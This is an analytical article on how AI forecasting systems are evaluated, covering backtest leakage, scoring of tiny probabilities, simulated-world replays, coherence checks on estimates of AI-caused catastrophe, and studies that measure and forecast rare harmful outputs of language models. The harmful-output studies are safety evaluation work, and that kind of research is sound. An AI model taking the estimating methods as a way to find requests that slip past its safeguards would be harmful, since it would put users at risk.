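Many other claims about AI forecasters come from backtests, in which a system forecasts past events and is supposed to use only information from before they happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak. Search engines return pages that have changed since their stated publication date. Even correctly dated results can give hints, because search engines rank old pages using later data. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before the COVID-19 pandemic prominently returned pages about the city's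 virology institute. Models' training data also sometimes includes information about events after their official cutoff.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. One backtest used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A question with that deadline can resolve by January 2024 only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial to forecast for a similar reason.

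Such selection is especially harmful for rare events. Some researchers generate questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One question asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Anyone asked in advance would have given a probability far below 1%. In a dataset with many such questions, well-calibrated forecasts of rare events would look much too low.

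ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid most of these leaks because forecasters answer before the outcome exists. ForecastBench still has a milder form of the selection problem. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, 57 had resolved by August 2026. A question about whether an unlikely event will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if the event happens. Until the deadlines pass, the resolved questions may contain too many unlikely events that came true.

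Live contests can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who thinks an election is a toss-up but picks one winner and bases all her other political forecasts on that guess. She fails badly half the time, but she is much more likely than an honest forecaster to top the leaderboard. This kind of gamble succeeds more often when the events are rare. A bot that rounds twenty independent forecasts of 0.5% down to zero will score slightly better about nine times in ten.

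### Forecasts below 1%

The institute's parity announcement and Metaculus' spring report do not separate forecasts below 1% from the rest, so readers cannot tell how many there were or how often the events happened. The closest figure comes from Dominus, who found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. In a pool of 3,175 resolved questions, that would be about 1,600. But this group does not distinguish a 4% chance from a 0.1% chance, and it also includes events priced near 100%.

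The comparison with superforecasters used far fewer questions. The superforecasters had answered 57 resolved market questions, of which fewer than half (at most 28) were near-certain. If the market prices were right, those 28 would produce one or two surprises at most, so a tie is almost no evidence of whether either side can tell 1% from 0.1%.

A large set of AI forecasts may cover far fewer events. Dominus analyzed 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, but most came from different systems answering the same few thousand questions. If 130 systems each give one event a 0.5% chance, there is only one outcome to check all 130 forecasts against.

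The scores would barely change if a system handled tiny probabilities badly. If Cassi's system had raised every forecast below 1% to 1%, its average Brier score on market questions would have worsened by at most 0.0001, even if all its forecasts had been below 1% and none of the events had happened. That is about 0.02 points on the Brier Index, where Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions was 1 point. In FutureEval, a bot team that forecasts 1% when the Pros forecast 0.1% loses 0.9 points on that question if the event does not happen, which lowers its average over 99 questions by less than 0.01 points.

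Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts stay too far from 0% and 100%. In Dominus' data, entries did worst relative to the market on questions where the market price was close to either extreme. Relative to the market, their average Brier score was 0.035 worse on these questions than on the most uncertain ones. A forecast of 19% would do about that much worse than the market if the price was near zero and the event didn't happen. But a few confident mistakes could produce the same average, so the result doesn't prove that the systems avoid extreme forecasts. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013.

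Good Judgment gives a clearer example from September 2025. About a week before the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, and the market put it in the low 90s. The estimate from the AI system in the *Financial Times* test was below 90%, implying a chance of more than 10% for the unlikely outcome of no cut. The superforecasters scored best, but a single decision is not enough evidence that 0% was a better estimate than 2%.

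The answer format also makes very small probabilities hard to record. The standard prompt for Metaculus' bots specifies a final answer in the form "ZZ%", from 0 to 100, so a bot that follows it has no natural way to write 0.1%. Whatever the prompt, Metaculus does not accept forecasts below 0.1%. The standard prompt also states that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which pushes estimates for unusual events down.

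Reinforcement learning can cause the opposite error, as in the models that learned to give exactly 0% to unlikely events. Bot makers who answered Metaculus' spring survey also warned that misreading resolution criteria can cause catastrophic misses. If a bot confidently misreads one question in 200, events to which it gives a 0.01% chance will happen far more often than once in 10,000, however well it reasons about the other questions.

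Alexander asked two AI forecasters, from the companies FutureSearch and Preseen, about two unlikely outcomes. They gave 7% and 8.8% for the chance that Americans will catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. They gave 1% and 2.2% for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. The AI estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on the first question and more than two on the second. Two questions are too few to show that disagreement grows as probabilities shrink, but anyone with access to several forecasters could repeat this with hundreds of questions.

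ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and outcomes, so researchers could also check the forecasts below 1% directly. They could add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened, counting each event only once for each system. Separating forecasts that closely match the market price from those that depart from it would help, since the first group mainly tests the market. The result would still cover only ordinary events over short periods, and it would depend on a few surprises.

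### Conditional questions

AI systems did poorly in the institute's earlier test of conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander writes that the models seemed not to understand the concept fully. The institute is preparing a new benchmark, with results expected in early 2027.

The parity finding does not cover this skill. ForecastBench's original design included pairs of events and asked models for the probability of every combination, such as both happening or only the first. Dividing the probability that both happen by the probability of the first gives the conditional probability of the second. But Karger and colleagues left the pairs out of the questions for people because superforecasters' time is expensive, so there is no human score to compare with.

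Conditional forecasts about unlikely conditions are also hard to check, because an evaluator can score them only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 1% chance, an evaluator will be able to score about ten of every 1,000 questions.

### AI progress

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance. Alexander cites an example from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems, chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize.

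One such miss is compatible with good calibration, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. But other forecasts about AI from the same year erred in the same direction. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one did. In a survey published in February 2026 and summarized by Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. If Eclibra's October figures are right, AI had already edged ahead that year, though the lead was too small to be sure it was real.

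Alexander adds that some experts see no special problem with forecasts about AI. The misses are not independent, because they all stem from the same rapid improvement in models. People also remember surprises better than forecasts that came true. Even so, a forecaster who had given the Millennium Problem a 25% chance would now have 5-to-1 evidence in her favor from that question alone.

This weakness matters more for AIRO than a poor record on football or interest rates would, because the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe depends partly on how fast AI improves. If AIRO's models underestimate that speed, their estimates of the risk over the next few years are probably too low, but nobody knows by how much. A missed 5% forecast about mathematics does not show whether a 0.01% forecast of mass death should be 0.02% or 0.1%, because the chance of mass death also depends on what powerful AI would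 do and how well people could control it.

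## Experiments in which the outcome or the true probability is known

Researchers can test a forecaster without waiting for future events. They can hide the later part of an old record, such as measles cases from the 1930s, and ask for a forecast of it, or they can ask about a simulated world and then run the simulation. They can also run the simulation thousands of times from the same starting point to measure an event's true probability, which they can't do for real-world events. This lets them check even an estimate of 0.1%.

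### Scoring a range of outcomes

Many of these experiments ask how large a quantity will be. A model typically answers with five quantiles, the values that it thinks the outcome has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. The pinball loss grades each quantile separately. If the model states the value *x* for the quantile at level *τ* and the outcome is *y*, then

pinball loss = *τ*(*y* − *x*) if *y* ≥ *x*, and (1 − *τ*)(*x* − *y*) if *y* < *x*.

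Suppose a model's 90% quantile for next month's measles cases is 1,000. If there are 1,500 cases, the loss is 0.9 times the difference of 500, or 450. If there are 500 cases, the difference is the same but is multiplied by 0.1, so the loss is 50. Because each case above the quantile adds nine times as much loss as each case below it, a forecaster minimizes her expected loss by choosing a value that she expects the outcome to exceed one time in ten.

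The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole distribution:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and **1**[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question of whether the outcome will be at most *z*, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. Lower scores are better. The score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so one forecast that is wrong by a million cases can outweigh hundreds that are wrong by a thousand.

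### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models can make worse long-range forecasts when a quantity grows quickly and the growth may suddenly reverse. Their first test used Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The researchers stopped 55 games at turn 60 and gave each model a written report on the state and history of the world. The model then forecast a civilization's treasury, territory, population, overall score, and numbers of cities and technologies at seven horizons from 30 to 210 turns ahead.

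They compared the models' accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rank correlation that is +1 if the more capable model is always more accurate and −1 if it is always less accurate. For 28 models graded by the CRPS, the correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). The correlation was +0.45 on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, graded by the Brier score.

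The type of question does not explain the contrast. For the four quantities that often fell, Merrill and colleagues converted the quantile forecasts into probabilities that the outcome would exceed its median across the 55 worlds. The correlation was +0.50 when they graded these probabilities by the Brier score and −0.51 when they graded the original forecasts by the CRPS.

The reversal came from the upper quantiles. More capable models detected growth more readily and raised their 90% quantile accordingly, while their 10% quantile hardly changed. When a war or a collapse ended the growth, the outcome fell far below the raised quantile. For the 90% quantile alone, the correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. There was no reversal for technologies and overall score, the two quantities that rarely or never decline.

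### Epidemics with and without runaway growth

A strategy game has many features that could confuse a model, so Merrill and colleagues next generated 50 artificial epidemics from a standard model. In it, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, and

new infections per day = *β* × *S* × *I* / *N*,

where *S* is the number of susceptible people, *I* the number infected, *N* the population, and *β* the rate of transmission. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts *β* by 30% to 70%. The language models saw the first 60 days as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days further.

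More capable models did worse on these epidemics, with a correlation of −0.62. They did better on control series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, with a correlation of +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A drop alone therefore does not cause the reversal.

Compounding explains much of the difference. If an epidemic with typical settings kept growing at its early rate of 15% a day for 210 more days, daily infections would increase more than five-trillion-fold. A straight line that had risen from zero for 60 days would grow only 4.5-fold over the same 210 days.

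Because capable models differ from weaker ones in size, training data and developer, among other ways, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Two had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and two had 405 billion. At each size, one was a "base" model, trained only to continue text, and the other was an "instruct" model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. Each model continued each of 100 artificial epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times, and the researchers calculated the CRPS from these continuations.

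| Llama 3.1 model | Median error, epidemics | Trimmed mean error, epidemics | Trimmed mean error, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

The table shows the CRPS at 210 days, and the trimmed means leave out the most extreme series. Larger size and instruction training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. The further training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. An error of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ is absurd for populations of at most a million people, but the models were not told that the numbers counted people. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the different kinds of further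 training Meta used.

### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

The same pattern appeared in four sets of historical data when the models saw only the numbers.

| Data | Models | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months after 2005 | 30 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 30 | −0.59 |
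| US measles, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | 28 | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | 27 | +0.14 |
| Historical US influenza epidemics | 7 | +0.22 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation data because growth was known to have reversed, so those results don't show how often such failures would happen in practice. The measles data are a fairer test because they cover 1,339 combinations of state and season from before the vaccine, including mild seasons. At two weeks ahead, more capable models were still better, with a correlation of +0.64 between capability and performance.

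Influenza showed no reversal. Even the fastest-growing historical flu epidemics overshot by a median factor of only about three, much less than the worst measles outbreaks. This fits the explanation that a reversal requires very fast growth, but neither influenza correlation was distinguishable from zero, and seven models are too few to show much.

Telling the models what the numbers meant helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date of the COVID-19 series raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles at 20 weeks, telling the models that the data described a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08. For hyperinflation, naming the data changed nothing, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the episodes. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them, but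 it then extended the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

### Which part of the tail went wrong

At the longest Freeciv horizon, only 61% of outcomes for the four quantities that often declined fell below the average model's 90% quantile, so these quantiles were usually too low. The more capable models came closer to 90%, but they scored worse because they occasionally set the quantile far too high. A 90% quantile of 1,000,000 for an outcome of 100 incurs a penalty of 99,990 points, about as much as 130 forecasts with a 90% quantile of 150 for an outcome of 1,000.

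Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores for measles at nine thresholds, from one that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded. More capable models tended to do better at every threshold. Since the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, the extra losses probably came from even higher case counts, which seldom or never occurred. In a minority of seasons, the models gave too much probability to extreme outcomes, which ordinary yes-or-no questions did not reveal.

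The later *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reported results in November for 24 models forecasting Freeciv games at horizons up to 150 turns. More capable models were more accurate at every horizon, and the overall correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.59. Merrill and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of −0.36 at 150 turns, so the shorter horizons cannot fully explain the difference. But the new study did not include forecasts of treasuries, which had shown the strongest reversal, and many of its questions were about counts that can only grow. The evidence therefore does not show that more capable models are worse at forecasting extremes in general.

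In both studies, the models' upper quantiles were too low on most questions. In the November study, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75% quantile 55.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. For measles 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded it 82.3% of the time. If AIRO's models have the same bias, AI's future capability score will exceed their 75% quantile more than 25% of the time.

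None of these results tests a probability near 0.1%. The quantiles in the study by Merrill and colleagues stop at 10% and 90%. Two models could give the same 90% quantile, yet one could put the probability of reaching ten times that level at 5% and the other at 0.01%. The most capable model Merrill and colleagues tested was Claude Opus 4.6, with an index score of 155, compared with 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. They set most models to their lowest level of reasoning in the epidemic and historical tests, although more reasoning barely changed the long-range measles forecasts of the three models they checked.

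### Running the same world a thousand times

A saved game can have many futures, because the program uses random numbers to decide events such as battles. When researchers reload the game with a new "seed", the number that starts the random sequence, they get a different future from the same position. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a June paper that introduced the simulated benchmark, resolved each question with a single continuation. They proposed repeated replays as a later step. In the November study, Lee and colleagues ran 1,000 replays from each saved position and calculated the true probability as

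*q* = replays in which the event happened / all replays.

The replays also show the full distribution of a quantity. If a question asks for a city's population in ten years, the evaluator can compare the model's quantiles with the 1,000 answers from the replays. For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator can calculate the average penalty for a wrong probability across the replays, so the result doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome.

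For rare events, Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, the open-source release of the city-building game *SimCity*. They let 15 cities run without a mayor and paused each one twice. At each pause, they asked 25 questions for each of four time horizons, such as whether a nuclear reactor would melt down or two floods would strike. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 had a true probability above zero and no higher than 5%, with an average of 1.5%.

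All 24 models overestimated the probability of these rare events. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and none scored better than a constant forecast of 5%. Sixteen scored better than a forecast equal to the same event's frequency in other cities. More capable models overestimated less, with a correlation of −0.68 between capability and average forecast. On 300 rare events in Freeciv with an average true probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

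These figures do not prove that the models are badly calibrated, because the researchers picked the questions by their true probability. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but a detail found only in the saved game makes the chance of a meltdown 0.2% in one and 9.8% in the other. The best possible forecast from the report is 5% for both. Only the safer city enters the set of rare events, where the forecast looks 25 times too high. The frequencies from other Freeciv games should be roughly right on average over all the candidate questions, but they also gave the rare events an average probability of 17%. Much of the apparent overestimation could therefore come from the selection. An evaluator could avoid this effect by grouping the questions by forecast, as Lerch and colleagues recommend.

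Lack of information does not explain all of the models' errors. In a separate simulation of an epidemic among 5,000 people, the models were given everything they needed for a simple forecast, but a calculation with the standard epidemic equations still beat 17 of the 24 models.

The replays also allow tests of conditional forecasts. After making a forecast in Freeciv, each model was told one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that two civilizations had gone to war, and answered again. When the fact mattered, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount, and on average their accuracy did not improve. AIRO's estimates of the risk under faster AI progress also depend on how well models adjust a forecast to a given condition.

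### A test of 0.1% estimates

The published experiment cannot distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, because the scoring program raised every answer below 0.1% to 0.1% before applying the log score. Also, 1,000 replays are too few, since an event with a true probability of 0.1% happens once on average and often not at all. For 826 of the Micropolis questions, the event never happened, which by the rule of three shows only that its probability was probably below 0.3%.

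More replays would solve this. If an event has probability *q* per replay, the relative standard error of the probability measured from *N* replays is about 1/√(*Nq*), which is about 32% for 10 expected occurrences and 10% for 100. A ten-year replay in Micropolis takes about 0.11 seconds on one processor core.

| True probability | Replays for about 10 occurrences | Replays for about 100 occurrences | Time for 100 occurrences on one core |
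|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 18 minutes |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 3 hours |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 31 hours |

Ten thousand replays would be enough to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from 1% or 0.01%, because the event would happen about 10 times rather than about 100 times or once. Running 4,500 trials takes about eight minutes in Micropolis, but would take 4,500 years with one real question a year. Freeciv is much slower: 8,000 replays took 27 cloud machines about three hours, so 100,000 replays of each of the eight games would take the same machines nearly two weeks.

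The evaluator should choose the events with one batch of replays and measure their probabilities with another. Otherwise chance would bias the measured probabilities. For example, an event with a true probability of 0.03% has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 replays. If the evaluator kept only events that happened in those replays and used the same replays to measure their probabilities, she would record this event's probability as at least 0.1%, more than three times the true value. An accurate forecaster would then appear to underestimate it.

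She would also need many different worlds, because a model's misunderstanding of one city could distort its answers to a hundred questions about that city, and extra replays would not fix that. The prompt should allow answers such as 0.01%, and the scoring program should not round them up. She could ask some models for percentages and others for odds, then use the replays to see which format gives better answers.

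Good results would show that a model can distinguish small probabilities in a world with fixed, simple rules, but not that it can do so for a global catastrophe. The models' training data probably includes descriptions of these games, and a rare disaster in Micropolis often comes from a rate that a programmer wrote into the code. Nobody has written down the rate for an AI-caused catastrophe, and the hardest part of forecasting one may be thinking of how it could happen. Poor results would be easier to interpret, because if a model confused 0.1% with 1% throughout a simple simulated world, there would be little reason to trust its estimate of 0.01% for a real catastrophe.

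Some evidence suggests that models that forecast well in the simulations also forecast well elsewhere. The models' ranking in the November study correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on Metaculus' FutureEval, but only at 0.37 with that on ForecastBench. General capability could explain this agreement, since the link was no longer clearly different from zero after Lee and colleagues adjusted for it. Alexander makes a narrower case for the method. He accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a strategy game, but thinks the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasts may be similar in both.

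### Rare outputs of language models

Language models produce rare events whose probabilities researchers can measure by repeating a request many times. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

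Ten thousand answers per request are expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. It draws samples from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the difference. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an output *x* under the real model and *r*(*x*) its probability under the substitute, the estimate from *k* samples is

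estimate = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*r*(*x*ᵢ),

where *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not.

A dice example shows why this works. The chance of rolling four sixes in a row is 1 in 1,296, so a researcher who makes 500 attempts with a fair die would expect 0.4 successes and would usually see none. If she uses a loaded die that lands on six half the time, she would expect 31. Each success is 81 times as likely with the loaded die as with the fair one, so she counts it as 1/81 of a success. On average, one-sixteenth of her attempts succeed, and 1/16 × 1/81 gives the correct probability of 1/1,296. Her relative error is about 17%, and she would need about 43,000 attempts with the fair die to match it.

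For language models, the estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weaker for the rarest outputs because Angell and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary samples per request as their reference. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, these contain one harmful answer on average and often none. Agreement over many requests is reassuring, but 10,000 samples are too few to confirm a single estimate that small.

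Importance sampling will also usually underestimate the risk if the substitute almost never produces one type of harmful answer, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. The result also applies only to the exact wording of the request. Innocent rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A model may pass a test of 1,000 requests and then receive a billion from the public, a few of them much riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how risky the worst requests in a large deployment will be by extrapolating from the worst requests in a small test.

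They first measure the probability *p* that each test request produces the unwanted behavior, even if it is tiny, and convert it into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given value tends to fall in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that one request in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Extending the line then gives a probability of at least 0.2% for one request in 10,000, and at least 1.7% for one in 100,000. The highest risk grows with the number of requests, even though the developer has never seen a failure.

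The researchers made forecasts for deployments of up to 90,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider set of tests, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores forecast too low a risk 72% of the time.

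The straight line fails if the deployment contains a dangerous kind of request that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a type of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of that type, while a deployment with ten billion would include about a hundred. If a model's behavior on common prompts is a poor guide to its behavior on the rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can predict the danger.

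They found the problem in real data, using prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer to such a prompt with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low on average for all eleven models. Part of the error was random noise. Another part came from the shape of the tail, because the line is too low when risk rises faster among the rarest prompts than it did in the test.

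Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by training the models until their highest risks followed the straight line. In two artificial settings, the training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst risks. Developers can use this method to make a model's failures predictable, but it does not help with forecasting global catastrophes because it requires changing the system being forecast.

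These methods calculate risks from samples, but they could also supply the answers for a test of judgment. An evaluator could describe a small language model and a harmless rare output, such as a particular word in an unrelated story, and ask AI forecasters how often it appears. She could then estimate the true frequency by repeated or importance sampling and grade the forecasts with a rule suited to tiny probabilities, such as the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. The forecasters would have to reason about an unfamiliar system, as they do with catastrophes, although they would learn little about wars or institutions.

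### Dice and other problems with exact answers

The easiest way to know the true probability is to calculate it. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sentences about coins, dice and similar problems in which the text implied the probability of each possible next word. For example, a model should be equally likely to continue a description of a fair coin toss with "heads" or "tails". Even the best models tested were poorly calibrated. GPT-4o mini often picked the option that came first in the prompt, whatever its probability, and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second.

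This experiment measured how often a model would write each word, which can differ from the probability it states when asked. A model that always writes "heads" may still answer correctly that the chance is 50%. The result is still relevant to AIRO, which uses stated probabilities, because it shows that irrelevant details such as word order can affect a model's output even when the correct answer is simple. The models tested are also old, and a current one with a calculator should solve most dice problems easily.

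Easy problems are still useful for checking elicitation. The chance of rolling five sixes in a row is 1 in 7,776, or about 0.013%, close to AIRO's twelve-month estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe. An evaluator could ask a model for this probability as a percentage, as odds and as a decimal, with and without examples of other rare events. If the model works out the right fraction but reports 1% because the form accepts only whole percentages, the error comes from the form, not the model's reasoning. Harder problems, such as a long card game that the model has to judge without a calculator, would show whether its quick estimates stay accurate as probabilities shrink. All these problems supply the rules, whereas a forecaster of catastrophes has to decide which rules apply.

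## Checks that need no outcome: consistency and agreement

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe next year and a 0.04% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, and we can tell without waiting for the outcome. Her estimates are incoherent, meaning that they break the laws of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the classical reason to care, which is that incoherent probabilities expose a bettor to a sure loss. If she bought a $1 contract on the AI-caused catastrophe for 0.1 cents and sold one on any catastrophe for 0.04 cents, she would lose at least 0.06 cents whatever happened, because the second contract pays out whenever the first does.

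### Four rules for risk estimates

Extending the period cannot lower a probability, so the estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 must be at least as high as the one for 2030. An AI-caused catastrophe cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. An event that kills at least 800 million people cannot be more likely than one that kills at least 100,000, because the first always includes the second. By the law of total probability, the forecasts for every possible condition, each weighted by the chance of that condition, must average to the unconditional forecast. Ord and colleagues used the same law to account for the chance that an argument is flawed.

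AIRO's launch figures allow a rough check using the fourth rule. The estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67% on the assumption of faster AI progress. If 0.67% were the average for the upper half of possible AI capability scores, the lower half would have to average 0.27%. A model that gave 0.4% for the lower half alongside the other two figures would be inconsistent.

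AIRO's published medians satisfy the first two rules at every horizon. They would still do so if they were all divided by ten, so these rules cannot reveal an error that changes every estimate by the same factor.

### AIRO's estimates year by year

Comparing the horizons is more revealing. AIRO's estimates were 0.01% for the twelve months to September 2027 and 0.47% for the period to the end of 2030. The difference of 0.46 percentage points is the risk for the 3.3 years in between, or about 0.14% a year, which is 14 times the first year's risk. The table applies the same calculation to the later periods. Each figure is the average annual probability, assuming no catastrophe has happened before the period begins.

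| Period | Caused by AI | Any cause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% | 0.39% | 0.1% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.14% | 0.24% | 0.1% |

The rise in AI risk does not make the estimates inconsistent. AI systems may be unable to kill 800 million people today but may be far more capable in 2029 and control more laboratories, weapons and infrastructure. The annual risk could rise by about 0.06 percentage points a year and reach 0.25% by the end of 2030, which would fit the average of 0.29% over the following two decades.

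The last column is harder to explain. It covers catastrophes with other causes, such as nuclear wars and natural pandemics, yet the annual risk rises sixfold after the first year and later falls by almost half. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament implied a much steadier risk of nuclear catastrophe, at about 0.06% a year up to 2030, 0.07% up to 2050 and 0.04% after that.

Two features of the questions could explain part of the jump. AIRO counts a catastrophe as AI-caused only if AI was the "proximate cause", so an attack that terrorists planned with AI's help might belong in the last column. And a war or epidemic that starts late in the twelve months may not kill a tenth of humanity before the period ends. Another possible explanation is that the models' short-term estimates are too low, in which case the 0.01% for AI may be too low as well.

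The rise also has implications for AIRO's future estimates, because a coherent forecaster cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If she now gives the second year a risk of 0.07%, as in the steady climb above, she must expect her estimate at the start of that year to average 0.07%. AIRO's twelve-month figure should therefore be about 0.07% in September 2027, provided the same models make both forecasts. If it stayed at 0.01% year after year while the longer-term estimates stayed high, the models would keep predicting a rise in risk that their later twelve-month estimates did not show.

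One low reading would prove little, because the same average could come from a 95% chance that the estimate stays at 0.01% and a 5% chance that it jumps to 1.2%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which language models broke a related rule about how beliefs may change, but did so less after further training.

All these figures are medians across four models, and the medians can be incoherent even if each model's estimates are coherent. If every model assigns a lower probability to AI-caused catastrophe than to catastrophe from all causes, the medians will keep that order, but the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose two models assign 0.01% to an AI-caused catastrophe and 0.09% to one from any other cause, a third assigns 0.09% and 0.01%, and the fourth assigns 0.01% to each. The medians are 0.01% for AI and 0.05%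 for other causes, which add up to 0.06%, but the median for the total is 0.10%.

The 14-fold rise may therefore not match the change in any single model's forecasts, because the two middle models at twelve months may not be the middle two for 2030. A researcher could check this by repeating the calculation on each model's own forecasts.

She could also ask the models to explain the rise, but their answers might not identify what causes it. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models, most of them small, predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on, for 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus events. The predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle did.

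### How often language models contradict themselves

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed testing systems this way when nobody can grade their answers. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events years ahead. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. When it forecast quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-meter world record, 16% of its answers were seriously out of order. Bayes' rule requires that P(*A* | *B*)P(*B*) equal P(*B* | *A*)P(*A*), and 58.8% of GPT-4's answers violated it badly.

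Correcting one kind of inconsistency did not correct the others. When researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, its rate of serious failures fell to 2.9% on opposites but rose to 68.6% on Bayes' rule.

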